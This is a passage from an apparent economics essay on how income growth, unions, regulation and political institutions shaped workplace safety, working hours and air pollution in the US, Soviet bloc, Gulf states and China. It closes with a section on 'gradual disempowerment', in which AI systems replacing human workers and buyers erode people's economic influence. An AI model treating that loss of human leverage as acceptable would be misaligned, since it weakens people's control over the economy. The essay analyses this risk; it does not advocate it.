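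The best estimates cluster around 1, so we can't tell from the wage evidence which side of the threshold Americans are on. But the threshold is probably too strict for factories, because guards, switches and helmets are manufactured goods, which have tended to get cheaper relative to wages. Safety that takes up workers' time, such as a slower production line, gets more expensive as wages rise and is closer to what the model describes.

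### Unions, compensation, machinery and the law

Income had grown before without much effect on safety. Costa and Kahn cite research showing that the death rate in American coal mining was flat from 1904 to 1930, while the country became considerably richer. So either demand for safety was still too weak or miners had no good way to press for it.

Unions may explain the change. They were strongest in the 1940s and 1950s, when most of the fall in deaths occurred, and they worked hard on safety. A union can find out which machines are dangerous and make it less risky for a member to refuse to use one. Firms also moved away from piece rates, which reward workers for hurrying. The role of unions is compatible with the income-effect account, since they are one way workers' demand for safety reaches an employer. But workers may have wanted safer jobs all along, and may have gained the power to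 get them by organising rather than by becoming richer.

State workers' compensation schemes, which pay injured workers without requiring them to prove that the employer was at fault, also became more generous in those decades. Where an employer's contributions depend on its accident record, each accident costs it money even if its workers never ask for higher wages. More generous benefits should have lowered the compensating wage, because better-insured workers need less extra pay for taking risks, but the compensating wage rose.

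New machinery is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in deaths. A mining company may buy a digging machine because it moves more coal, but the machine also takes men away from the coal face. That would have saved lives regardless of how much workers valued safety. Machinery would not explain why the extra pay for dangerous work rose, but it could have prevented most of the deaths even while demand for safety was growing. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, and Costa and Kahn do not try to.

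The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets and enforces safety rules at work, cannot have caused the main fall in workplace deaths, because Congress passed the law that created it only in 1970. Before 1960, states did most of the regulating. Studies that Costa and Kahn review found that federal coal mining laws of 1941 and 1969 reduced deaths, but that state mining laws in the early 1900s did not.

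Evidence on OSHA itself is also mixed. One study in their review found that its health inspections improved firms' compliance with the rules, while another found an effect only for cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. There is clearer evidence from random inspections. *Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, describes a study of California's state inspectors by Levine, Toffel and Johnson. It found that inspections reduced injuries and their costs, with no detectable harm to firms' performance or profits. If firms can become safer at no visible cost, some had been overlooking worthwhile improvements, and the wage premium had not been enough to make them look.

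The benefits reached workers with little power. In 1940, non-white men worked in industries with 0.041 more deaths per million hours than white men in the same broad sector with similar education. That gap was about half as large as the fall in the average death rate over the next 40 years, and by 1980 it had disappeared. These figures are industry averages, so they don't show who did the most dangerous tasks within each industry, and later data on individual deaths still show somewhat higher rates for black workers. Official statistics can also miss some workers entirely. Taiwan's official death rates left out foreign workers, whose number grew from about 3,000 at the end of 1991 to more than 300,000 by 2003, so part of the recorded improvement there may be danger that passed to people outside the statistics.

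### When machines do the dangerous work

Workers can bargain for safety this way only if employers need them. The fifty roofers got their rail because each could demand an extra $2,000 a year for the danger. If a roofing machine cost only $500 a year more than a roofer, none of them could demand more than $500 before the employer bought machines instead. The danger would then cost the employer at most $25,000 a year in extra pay, too little to justify an $80,000 rail. The roofers' bargaining power would therefore fall as soon as the machine was for sale, even if nobody had bought one.

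If machines replace roofers, no roofers will die in falls. Automation could prevent many deaths in mining and construction this way, without workers having to bargain for safety. But suppose the guard rail that protected the roofers also kept tools from falling onto the pavement. The people walking below earned no wage from the employer, so they couldn't demand higher pay for the risk. They were safer because the roofers wanted to be safe. Once the roofers are gone, the employer saves nothing on wages by protecting the people below.

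Bystanders therefore need someone else to make the employer pay, such as a regulator or a court that awards damages. Regulators already use the price that workers set by bargaining over risk, even to protect people who haven't bargained, such as drivers. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million per death avoided for 2025, so it values a road barrier that should prevent two deaths at up to $28.4 million.

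If few people did dangerous work, agencies would have few wages from which to update that price. They would have to rely on surveys or on what people pay for safer cars and smoke alarms. The choice matters because, in the OECD's data, the most common kind of survey gives values about $2 million lower than wages do. Whichever figure is chosen, it protects the people on the pavement only if the agency has to use it.

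## Hours of work and free time

Workers can take the gains from growth as higher pay, safer jobs or more free time. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off and could work three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He thought they would soon meet the needs that don't depend on what others have, and would then rather do other things than earn more. But he admitted that the wish to be better off than the neighbours might never be satisfied.

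In 1930, Keynes predicted that people would work 15 hours a week within a century. Hours had already been falling, from about 69 a week for full-time American workers in 1830 to about 47 by 1930. That century is now nearly over, and full-time workers in most rich countries still work around 40 hours.

### Why a higher wage can mean fewer hours

A worker earns w an hour and works h hours, so her consumption is c = wh. Her well-being is

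U = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − a·h^(1+1/θ)/(1+1/θ).

The first term is the value of consumption, as in Stokey's model. The rest is the burden of working. Each further hour tires her more than the one before, and the smaller θ is, the faster the burden grows. The constant a scales the burden.

One more hour brings her w of consumption, which is worth w·c^(−σ) to her, and costs her a·h^(1/θ). She stops working when the two are equal. Replacing c with wh gives

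a·h^(σ+1/θ) = w^(1−σ).

When her wage rises by one per cent, her hours change by (1 − σ) ÷ (σ + 1/θ) per cent. If σ is above 1, the income effect of the raise is stronger than the substitution effect and she works less. If σ is below 1, she works more, and at σ = 1 the two effects cancel.

With σ = 2 and θ = 0.5, this comes to −1/4. If her wage grows by 2 per cent a year, her hours fall by about 0.5 per cent a year, and a 40-hour week shrinks to about 31 hours in fifty years. Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week would require a much stronger income effect. With σ = 2, an eightfold rise in the wage cuts the 47-hour week of 1930 to 28 hours. Cutting it to 15 would require σ to be above 4.5.

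The threshold of 1 also appeared in the models of pollution and safety, where it depended on the doubtful assumption that the cost of the good rises in proportion to income. The assumption is safe for free time, because an hour off costs an hour's pay. Falling hours are therefore good evidence of a strong income effect, as long as workers chose to work less.

### A slow fall, with an American exception

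*Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2020) found that hours worked fall by a little under 0.5 per cent a year, across countries and over the long run. At that rate, they halve in roughly 150 years. Boppart and Krusell explain the decline with preferences in which the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect, no matter how rich people become.

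Most economists had assumed that the two effects cancel, because American hours showed no trend after the Second World War. Boppart and Krusell regard the postwar United States as the exception. In *How much will you work in the future?* (2016), Krusell points out that hours in France and Germany fell by about 1 per cent a year over the same period. He suggests that American hours held up because of tax and benefit cuts in the 1980s, women's entry into paid work, the large number of baby boomers of working age, and stagnant wages for most workers.

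The last reason is easy to check against the model. *Why Aren't We Working Less?* (Dermendzhiev 2026), a data essay, reports that output per hour in American business has risen by 138 per cent since 1979, while the median full-time worker's weekly earnings have risen by only 13 per cent after inflation. With σ = 2 and θ = 0.5, a 138 per cent raise would cut hours by 19 per cent, and a 13 per cent raise by 3 per cent. Annual hours per American worker fell by 7 per cent in about half a century, which is closer to the prediction based on the typical worker's pay than to the one based on output. Average pay including benefits, however, rose by 56 per cent, which would imply a fall of about 11 per cent. American hours may therefore be less of an exception than they look, because the income effect depends on the income people receive.

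Taxes and benefits could also explain why people in richer countries work less. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues (2019) started from figures showing that adults work an average of 29 hours a week in the poorest third of countries and 19 in the richest third. They fitted a model that uses the same formula for well-being but adds taxes and government payments. In the model, the income effect accounts for 71 per cent of the relationship between income and hours, or about 80 per cent in a more detailed version. Output per hour is more than 16 times as high in the richest third as in the poorest, while taxes as a share of GDP are only about twice as high.

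Bick and colleagues needed only a mild income effect, with σ = 1.23, to get this result. With that value, a 10 per cent wage rise reduces hours by about 1 per cent. But they chose σ so that the model would match the hours people work. If rich countries also have stricter laws on working time, which the model leaves out, their estimate of the income effect will include the effect of those laws.

### Surveys from 160 countries

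Gethin and Saez (2025), in *Global Working Hours*, combined labour force surveys covering 97 per cent of the world's population and found only a weak relationship between a country's income and the hours its adults work. In *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund, they call the belief that people work less as the world gets richer "entirely wrong".

The NBER summary *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025) reports that adults, including those without jobs, work an average of 23 hours a week in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. The figure for low-income countries contradicts the 29 hours that Bick and colleagues used, which came from only 11 countries. Farm workers work about 40 hours a week at every level of development, while workers in manufacturing and services in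 middle-income countries average about 50, so hours can rise when people first leave farming.

Gethin and Saez then looked at age groups separately. Teenagers and people over 60 work much less in richer countries, but a country's income no longer predicted their hours once Gethin and Saez accounted for school attendance and pension coverage. Among people aged 20 to 59, men's hours fall and women's rise as countries develop, and in many countries the two changes cancel out. Americans in this age group averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and average about the same now.

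This seriously challenges the income-effect account, though much of the conflict with Boppart and Krusell comes from measuring different things. They studied mainly rich countries over a long period, so they did not see the low hours in poor farming countries. They also counted everyone. In figures cited by Bick and colleagues, hours for all American adults fell from 28 a week around 1900 to 24 today. If people aged 20 to 59 work as much as ever, younger and older adults must account for the fall, partly because more people are now retired.

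Neither set of figures measures free time, because both leave out housework. In a hypothetical couple in 1900, the husband did 55 hours of paid work a week and 5 of housework, while the wife did 5 of paid work and 55 of housework. In a hypothetical couple today, one partner does 35 hours of paid work and 15 of housework, and the other does 25 of each. Both couples average 30 hours of paid work per person, but the later couple has 20 more free hours a week between them. Nobody can check how typical this is, because no surveys of how people spent their whole day exist from before 1960 (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025, *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*).

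Counting teenagers' shorter working hours as free time overstates the gain in leisure, because much of the time goes on lessons. Gethin and Saez estimate that each percentage-point rise in school attendance lowers young people's average working time by a quarter of an hour a week, or about 25 hours a week for each extra pupil.

### Whether pensions and hours laws are a rival explanation

Gethin and Saez conclude that older people in rich countries work less because governments pay for pensions, "not because of higher incomes". That doesn't follow from their comparison. If rising incomes lead voters to demand pensions, and pensions let people retire, countries with the same pension coverage will have similar hours at age 65 whatever their incomes, even though rising incomes caused the whole change. Torras and Boyce's results on literacy, rights and smoke are ambiguous for the same reason.

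For pensions, I would not treat the two explanations as rivals without better evidence. </br>

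## Growth without votes: the Soviet bloc, oil states and China

Most of the pensions and pollution limits described so far came from governments that had to win elections. The economies in this section grew for decades under governments that did not have to, and each lacked different parts of the demand channel. The Soviet Union and its allies in Eastern Europe built heavy industry under central planning. Several monarchies around the Persian Gulf became rich from oil, without needing much work or tax from their citizens. China has had some of the fastest growth in history under a single party.

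| | Consumer choice | Free elections | State depended on its people's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc before 1989 | Very little | No | Yes |
| Gulf oil monarchies | Yes | Few or none | Little on citizens, heavily on foreigners |
| China | Yes | No | Yes |

Consumer choice here means that producers gain or lose according to what people buy. Soviet shoppers could choose among the coats in a shop, but a factory did not go bankrupt if its coats went unsold.

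### Air pollution under central planning

Soviet planners steered factories mainly by setting output targets, such as tonnes of steel, and managers earned bonuses for meeting them. A chimney filter used steel and electricity but added nothing to output. Managers also gained little from saving coal, because energy was cheap and the government usually covered a factory's losses. The World Bank's *Environmental Action Programme for Central and Eastern Europe* (1994) describes production under this system as hugely wasteful, and expects an end to energy subsidies and easy government money to reduce both pollution and costs. Fining a steelworks only moved money from one part of the government to another, because the state, as Sobell notes in *Approaching ecological barrier*, was both polluter and protector.

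Shahgedanova and Burt (1994), in *New Data on Air-Pollution in the Former Soviet-Union*, put Soviet emissions in 1988 at 79 per cent of the American total, from an economy about 54 per cent as large. The Soviet Union therefore emitted about 1.5 times as much pollution per unit of output, and the true ratio was probably higher, since Western estimates at the time tended to overstate Soviet output. *Emissions of SO2, NOx and CO2 in transition economies* also finds that Hungary, Poland and Russia had high emissions for the size of their economies, compared with France, Britain and the United States.

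The gap between the two Germanies was much wider. According to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament, East Germany emitted 239 kilograms of sulphur dioxide per person in 1983, more than five times West Germany's 45. East Germans also produced less per person, so the gap in emissions per unit of output was even wider. If they produced half as much as West Germans, it was more than tenfold.

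Geology accounts for some of this, because East Germany's only plentiful fuel was lignite, a soft brown coal that pollutes heavily for the heat it provides. The European Environment Agency found that the former East Germany emitted about 18 kilograms of sulphur dioxide for every tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with about 1 kilogram in the former West. It attributes the West's low figure to lower-sulphur fuel, but also to equipment that removes sulphur from chimney gases. In 1983, after public alarm about dying forests, West Germany adopted a rule requiring large power stations to control their sulphur emissions.

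### East Germany's switch to lignite

In 1982 the Soviet Union suddenly cut its deliveries of cheap oil to East Germany, and planners there replaced the oil with lignite. They kept up their exports of refined Soviet oil to the West, which earned foreign currency, so the country had to replace more oil than it had lost.

Lubczyk and Waldinger (2025), in *The Long-Term Effects of Air Pollution on Health and Labor Market Outcomes*, used this switch to measure how the smoke affected people. They compared counties within 60 kilometres of a lignite mine with counties further away, before and after 1982. Lignite crumbles and is expensive to transport, so most of the extra burning took place near the mines. Sulphur dioxide rose by 19 per cent in the nearby counties relative to the others, and infant deaths rose by 9 per cent, or about one more death for every thousand births. Counties near potash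 mines, which cause no such air pollution, had no similar increase, so mining in general was not the cause.

Families could do little about the pollution. The government kept air readings secret and restricted where people could live, and housing did not get cheaper where the air got worse. Lubczyk and Waldinger found that a given rise in pollution killed more infants in East Germany than comparable studies had found in places where people could protect themselves or move.

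The state's need for workers did not protect them from pollution. After reunification, Lubczyk and Waldinger followed people who had moved to the same county from different parts of East Germany. Those from the polluted areas were employed for about four and a half fewer months over the following decades than those from cleaner areas, and earned about 3 per cent less per day. So the smoke reduced what the economy could produce, but mostly years later, and planners had to meet the current year's target. The roofers who got their guard rail could refuse the job, but East German workers could not take their labour to another country and had no independent union to bargain for them.

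Sometimes a government did have to persuade people to stay. Czechoslovakia paid a bonus, which workers called "burial money", to people willing to live for more than ten years in a heavily polluted region (Los Angeles Times, 1989). This was a compensating wage, and the government paid it without removing the danger, as the New Idria mercury mine had done.

Some evidence suggests that people in the Soviet bloc were too poor to put clean air first. Time magazine reported that even Solidarity, the trade union that led Poland's struggle for democracy, balked at sharply cutting production at a steel mill whose smoke was corroding the old centre of Krakow. The CIA judged in *Industrial Pollution in the USSR* that Soviet officials feared a popular backlash if they raised prices to pay for pollution control. On this account, officials did worry about public opinion but expected people to be angrier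 about prices than about smoke.

Poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Britain passed its Clean Air Act in 1956, when it was not much richer than East Germany or Czechoslovakia would be in the 1980s. Environmental groups also formed in the Soviet bloc as soon as governments began to tolerate them. Before then, people could not easily demand less pollution when its level was a state secret.

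The Soviet bloc also counts against the idea, raised at the beginning, that clean air survived growth in the West only because firms and governments were bad at pursuing their targets. Soviet planning was inefficient and often missed its own targets, so if that idea were right, the planned economies should have had some of the cleanest air in the industrial world. Instead, their inefficiency made the air worse, because a factory that wastes coal makes more smoke. This does not refute Marklund and colleagues' theorem, which is about far more capable agents.

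### After 1989

Air pollution fell across the former Soviet bloc in the 1990s. Vukina, Beghin and Solakoglu studied 12 formerly planned economies and found that in many of them emissions fell mostly because manufacturing nearly collapsed. The remaining industry moved towards less polluting products in Poland, Hungary, Russia and some other countries, but in Ukraine, Bulgaria and several others, chemicals, metals and plastics kept or increased their share.

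Russia's emissions also fell a good deal between 1991 and 1999. But *Economic transition and environmental sustainability*, a study of those years, finds that the shrinking economy caused most of the fall, while pollution per unit of output decreased only slightly.

The Czech Republic is different, and its records are unusually detailed. *Decomposition Analysis of Air Pollutants During the Transition and Post-Transition Periods* (Ščasný, Ang and Rečka, 2019) uses measurements from each large fuel-burning plant. Together, these plants produced about 80 per cent of the country's sulphur dioxide. Emissions of each of the four pollutants studied fell by at least 74 per cent in the 1990s. The economy shrank badly at first but had regained its earlier size by the end of the decade, so lower output cannot explain why emissions stayed down.

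Ščasný and colleagues separated the scale and composition effects, then split the technique effect into three parts: fuel burned per unit of output, the mix of fuels, and pollution per unit of each fuel. The last two show whether plants were burning cleaner fuel or cleaning up their smoke. In 1997, for example, plants burned more fuel per unit of output, which alone would have raised sulphur dioxide emissions by 17.8 per cent. Cleaner coal and better filters cut emissions by 20.9 per cent, and switching between fuels cut them by another 0.9 per cent.

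These plants emitted less sulphur dioxide both because they used less fuel and because they burned it more cleanly. Between 1990 and 2016 the economy grew by 64 per cent, while the plants' fuel use fell by about 35 per cent and their sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 1,575,000 tonnes to 74,000. By a rough calculation, they used about 60 per cent less fuel per unit of economic output and emitted about 93 per cent less sulphur dioxide per unit of fuel.

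Market prices can explain much of the saving in fuel, because a firm that pays the full price for coal has a reason not to waste it. But a firm earns nothing by removing sulphur from its smoke. Ščasný and colleagues attribute the fall in emissions mainly to the 1991 air quality law. The country's first democratically elected government introduced this law, which gave large plants until the end of 1998 to meet strict limits. Without it, a market economy would still have been cleaner than the planned one, but much dirtier than the Czech Republic became.

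Emissions also followed the rules more closely than they followed income. By 1999 all the large plants had met their limits. Over the next decade the economy grew by more than 40 per cent, yet emissions hardly changed until 2008. They fell again, especially from 2014 to 2016, as plants prepared for new European Union limits. If richer Czechs wanted cleaner air in the early 2000s, their demand had little effect on these plants until a new rule required further cuts.

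Voters deserve only part of the credit, because the Czech government was also preparing to join the European Union and had to adopt its standards. Kahn (2003), in *New Evidence on Eastern Europe's Pollution Progress*, found that sulphur dioxide in the air fell in Hungary and Poland as well as the Czech Republic, because of both cleaner techniques and a cleaner mix of industries. Russia also held elections in the 1990s, but its progress on pollution was slow. The income-effect account would predict this, because Russians were getting poorer. A weak state would also explain it, since the government struggled even to collect taxes.

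### Oil revenue and the need for citizens

A government that relies on taxes has a financial interest in keeping its people able to work. Suppose that wages in a country total $40 billion a year and the government takes a quarter in tax. If smoke makes workers ill and lowers their earnings by 2 per cent, the government loses $200 million a year, so a clean-up that costs $150 million a year pays for itself. If the government instead got the same $10 billion from oil wells and did not tax wages, it would lose no revenue from the illness and would need some other reason to clean the air. A government that relied on revenue from AI systems could be in a similar position.

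Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because it lives on rent, the income from owning something valuable. They argue that people who pay taxes tend to demand a say in how the government spends the money, and a ruler who needs those taxes has to bargain with them. A ruler with oil can leave people untaxed, win support with public jobs and cheap fuel, and pay for a large police force in case that fails.

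Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports had more authoritarian governments, even outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities, such as crops, did not. Ross found tentative evidence that low taxes, generous spending and large security forces help explain the link. He also found some evidence that when a country gets rich from oil, fewer people move into factories and offices, where they could organise and press for democracy.

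Oil countries differ from others in more than oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared each country with itself as its resource wealth changed, using data going back to 1800. It found no systematic tendency for governments to become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil or minerals.

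Andersen and Ross replied that oil should not be expected to hinder democracy for most of this long period, because foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then took over the industry and its profits, and after that, oil-rich dictatorships became less likely to turn into democracies. This is a good reply, because the rentier argument is about money that reaches the ruler. In a later review, Ross (2015) finds robust evidence that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. This claim is narrower than the claim that oil creates dictatorships, and it fits Saudi Arabia better.

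It also fits Norway. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) contrasts Norway and Botswana with resource-rich countries that did badly. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969. Its government still had to face voters, and it continued to tax their wages. So oil revenue does not make a government ignore its people if they already have power over it.

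The Gulf monarchies are a more awkward counterexample. They give citizens free health care and schooling, and often secure government jobs, although they need little tax from those citizens and most hold no meaningful national elections. The rulers may fear revolt, want prestige or care about their subjects, but in any of these cases a government can treat people well without depending on their work.

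But this generosity is mostly limited to citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, close to nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do nearly all the construction work. For decades, sponsorship rules required foreign workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs. The Gulf economies depended heavily on these workers, but each was easy to replace with a new arrival, so few could hold out for safer conditions.

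The effect on air quality and safety at work is much less certain. Ross and his critics measured political rights, not pollution or accidents. Fine-particle levels in the Gulf are high, but much of the dust comes from the desert, so a simple comparison with Europe would not show how much governments did about pollution. Gulf authorities have often recorded the deaths of young migrant workers as natural or as heart failure without investigating the cause, which makes deaths from heat and overwork hard to count. The oil states show that a government can lose its financial need for citizens, but the evidence is too thin to support a firm conclusion about how this affects clean air or safety.

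### China after 2013

In January 2013, thick smog covered Beijing and much of northern China for weeks. The American embassy in Beijing had been publishing readings of fine particles (PM2.5) for several years, and Chinese cities were starting to publish theirs, so people could check how bad the air was. Public awareness and criticism reached new heights that year, according to *China's air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy* (2025) by AQLI, a University of Chicago project that estimates how much pollution shortens lives.

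In September 2013 the government issued an action plan that required the region around Beijing to cut fine particles by 25 per cent by 2017, and set smaller targets for the areas around Shanghai and Guangzhou. In March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war against pollution".

China had passed environmental laws before, but local leaders had often ignored them because their careers depended mainly on economic growth. The central government now gave each province an air-quality target and considered the results when judging officials. This resembles the version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in which a person stops the machine and adds a missing attribute to its score. But in China the party leadership revised the score, and the public could only hope to influence the leadership.

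The targets also gave local officials a reason to make the air look cleaner than it was. The central government therefore built a network of automatic stations that sent their readings directly to Beijing and published them every hour. Some officials still cheated. In 2017 a court jailed several people in Xi'an, including local environmental officials, for tampering with monitoring equipment, in some cases by stuffing cotton into the air intakes.

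Even so, the improvement was large. Caixin Global's *China tightens air quality standards for first time in 14 years* (2026) reports that the national average for fine particles fell by 59 per cent, from 68 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 28 in 2025. Beijing's average fell by 70 per cent, from 89.5 to 27. Over the same period the economy more than doubled, and the share of cities that met the air standards rose from less than a quarter to over 70 per cent, according to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

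AQLI bases its estimates on satellite data, which local officials cannot tamper with. EPIC's *China's air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy*, an earlier version of the AQLI article, reports that pollution fell 41 per cent between 2013 and 2022. The figure is lower partly because it covers a shorter period and partly because it includes the countryside as well as cities. It leaves no serious doubt that the air got much cleaner. But AQLI's *China factsheet* (2025) reports that pollution rose 3 per cent in 2023, the first rise since 2014, and was still more than five times the World Health Organization's guideline.

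Progress has since continued, but more slowly. Xinhua's *前三季度全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降3.9%* (2026) reports that fine particles averaged 24.9 micrograms across 339 cities in the first nine months of 2026, 3.9 per cent less than a year earlier. That figure leaves out the last months of the year, when heating makes the air worse. But in Beijing, Tianjin and 36 cities around them, the average rose by 12.1 per cent to 37.0.

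The government's new targets are modest. It wants the national average below 27 by 2030, which Xinhua's *China's air, water quality improves in first seven months* (2026) describes as a 10 per cent reduction from an official baseline of 30. But the average had already fallen to 28 in 2025. The new air quality standard lowers the annual limit from 35 to 25, but the government will not fully enforce it until 2031.

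### What Chinese households would pay

People in China could not demand cleaner air through elections, but they could buy air purifiers. In *Willingness to pay for clean air*, Ito and Zhang (2020) used purifier sales records to estimate how much people valued clean air. They based the estimate on how much extra people in places with dirtier air paid for purifiers that remove more particles.

Ito and Zhang estimated how much households would pay for cleaner air by comparing Chinese cities north and south of the Huai River. The government had long provided coal-fired winter heating only in cities north of the river, so the air there was dirtier for reasons unrelated to what households wanted. They estimate that a household would pay $1.34 a year to remove one microgram per cubic metre of airborne dust (PM10), and $32.70 a year to remove all the pollution from the heating policy. At the same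 rate, it would pay about $54 a year for a reduction of 40 micrograms.

These are small sums, though some buyers may not have known how harmful the air was. Ito and Zhang found that willingness to pay varied widely with income and how much people had heard about pollution. This supports the income-effect account but also suggests the public readings could have raised demand even if incomes had not risen.

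Purifiers did not clean the air outside. If anything, they gave the richest people less reason to press for a law, as did the clean suburbs that Torras and Boyce described.

### Why Chinese officials acted

Officials may have cleaned the air because people wanted it, because they feared unrest, or for reasons of their own. There is some evidence for each.

The plan came within months of the worst smog, which suggests that public anger mattered. The government has also created ways for people to complain. Beijing Youth Daily's *生态环境部：全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降6.2%* (2026) reports the environment minister's statement that central inspectors, in a programme that began in 2015, have visited every province three times and taken up more than 380,000 complaints from the public. The minister has an incentive to make the programme sound responsive, and the number of complaints does not measure how many led to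 cleaner air. Still, the decision to organise such a programme suggests that officials care what people complain about.

The government was much less welcoming of criticism it did not control. In early 2015, *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog by the journalist Chai Jing, drew more than a hundred million views within days before censors removed it from Chinese websites. The party wanted people to have cleaner air but did not want them to organise to get it, which looks more like fear of unrest than a wish to hear from the public.

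Officials also pursued the targets when people wanted something else. In the winter of 2017, some northern towns banned coal stoves before the replacement gas heating was ready, and families and schools went without heat until the ministry backed down. Voters might have weighed cleaner air against heating more carefully, since they would have suffered from both the smoke and the cold.

Some of the improvement came from policies with other aims. Qin and Chien (2026), in *China H1 2026 Air quality review*, find that electric vehicles have begun to make the air cleaner, while continued use of coal holds progress back. The government promoted electric cars partly to build an export industry and to import less oil. China's leaders also live in Beijing and breathe its air, so they are a little like the woman in Stokey's model who both runs the factory and suffers from the smoke. Beijing's air improved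 more than the national average, though it also started out dirtier.

I think acting out of fear of unrest is largely the same as responding to demand here. An official who closes a dirty plant because its neighbours might protest is still acting on what the neighbours want. But protests, unlike elections, frighten a government only while they are hard to suppress, and a government can get better at suppressing them without making the air cleaner.

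### Which missing link did most damage

None of the three had free elections that could remove a government, yet China cleaned its air and the Soviet bloc did not, so elections cannot be the only way to get clean air. China was just as undemocratic before 2013, while growth was making its air worse. Its institutions stayed much the same, but people became richer and better informed about the smog, and the leadership began to judge officials on air quality.

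The Soviet bloc depended on its people's work, but this did little to protect them because they could neither leave nor bargain. The lack of consumer choice did more damage, since it left factories with no reason to save fuel. But the Czech figures suggest that the lack of political pressure on polluters did the most damage. Sulphur dioxide per unit of fuel fell by far more than fuel per unit of output, and it fell because a law required it. Under Boyce's power-weighted rule, the people who breathed the smoke had almost no weight until someone in government had a reason to consider their interests. Elections gave Czech politicians that reason, and in China the fear of public anger seems to have had much the same effect.

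Three cases cannot prove this. The oil states add almost nothing to the comparison because their air and safety records are so uncertain. The Czech Republic got markets, elections and the prospect of European Union membership within a few years of one another, so even the detailed figures cannot fully separate their effects.

China also started its clean-up thirty years after East Germany turned to lignite, when much better equipment was available. The CIA reported that the Soviet Union could not get much of the pollution control technology it needed at home and was short of the foreign currency to import it. By 2013, China could buy or copy filters that American, Japanese and German firms had spent decades improving, largely because their own countries' laws required such filters. Some of the demand that cleaned China's air may therefore have come from voters in those countries.

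## An economy in which AI systems earn, buy and decide

In all the economies described so far, people did nearly all the work and nearly all the final buying. Soviet planners needed miners, and the Gulf monarchies needed foreign builders. If AI systems took over both roles, firms could prosper without human workers or customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could then lose their influence over the economy even if no AI system tried to take it.

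They begin with the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and the labour share, the part of national income that pays for human work, has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People steer production by spending, and most of them have money to spend because they can do useful work. A customer can count on finding coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas gain by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she earns money from her own work. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, her wage and the influence it gave her over what the economy makes go to someone else.

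People also influence firms and governments without trying to, because firms and governments need them. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence matters more than boycotts, strikes and votes, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy without it. The historical record only partly supports this view, since East Germany needed its workers and still let lignite smoke damage their health.

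Firms would have strong reasons to replace people with AI systems. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers, while a skilled worker takes years to train. Employers must also pay workers a minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions. These requirements mostly don't apply to AI systems, so the laws that protect workers give firms another reason to replace them.

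### Getting richer but counting for less

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, through stocks or government payments, but their share of total spending shrinks as AI systems control more of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment and some medicines might still be very cheap.

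Relative disempowerment could be bad for clean air. Suppose that each of a town's 10,000 households would pay $200 a year for clean air, or $2 million in total, and that keeping the air clean means running the local factory 1 per cent slower. The factory makes $100 million worth of goods a year, so clean air costs $1 million and is worth having. Decades later, the households' incomes have doubled and each would pay four times as much, or $8 million in total. But the factory now makes $10 billion worth of goods a year, mostly for other machines, and running it 1 per cent slower costs $100 million. A regulator who counted every dollar equally would let the factory pollute, even though the townspeople are richer and want clean air more than before. They would still get clean air if the factory could stop the pollution with a cheap filter instead of slowing down.

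### Whether wages would disappear

Wages might survive. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. Computing power is still scarce at any moment, so a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. In the long run,

wage ≤ value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker.

Workers in this model are disempowered in relative terms. Their average wages are higher than before such AI existed, but stop growing while the economy keeps growing with its stock of computers. If machines have a thousand times the computing power needed to replace every worker, labour's share of income is at most about 0.1 per cent.

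Restrepo's limit on wages also caps the extra pay that workers can demand for danger, as the roofing machine did for the roofers.

The result depends on unlimited growth in computing power and the energy to run it. If land or energy ran short, wages could end up much lower. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites Matthew Barnett's argument that owners of such fixed resources could take an ever larger share of income, and that wages could fall below what a person needs to live.

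When automation reduces wages, owners receive the money that workers lose, and they can spend it or build more machines with it. In one version of the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by 18 per cent, while low-skilled households with few savings consume less than they would have without it. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) instead predicts that lost wages will cause a self-reinforcing collapse in demand unless governments redistribute income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the evidence on whether AI has so far displaced workers across the economy as mixed.

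### Revenue from AI and revenue from oil

Drago and Laine compare income from AI with income from oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would lose the financial reason to look after people, as a government funded by oil does.

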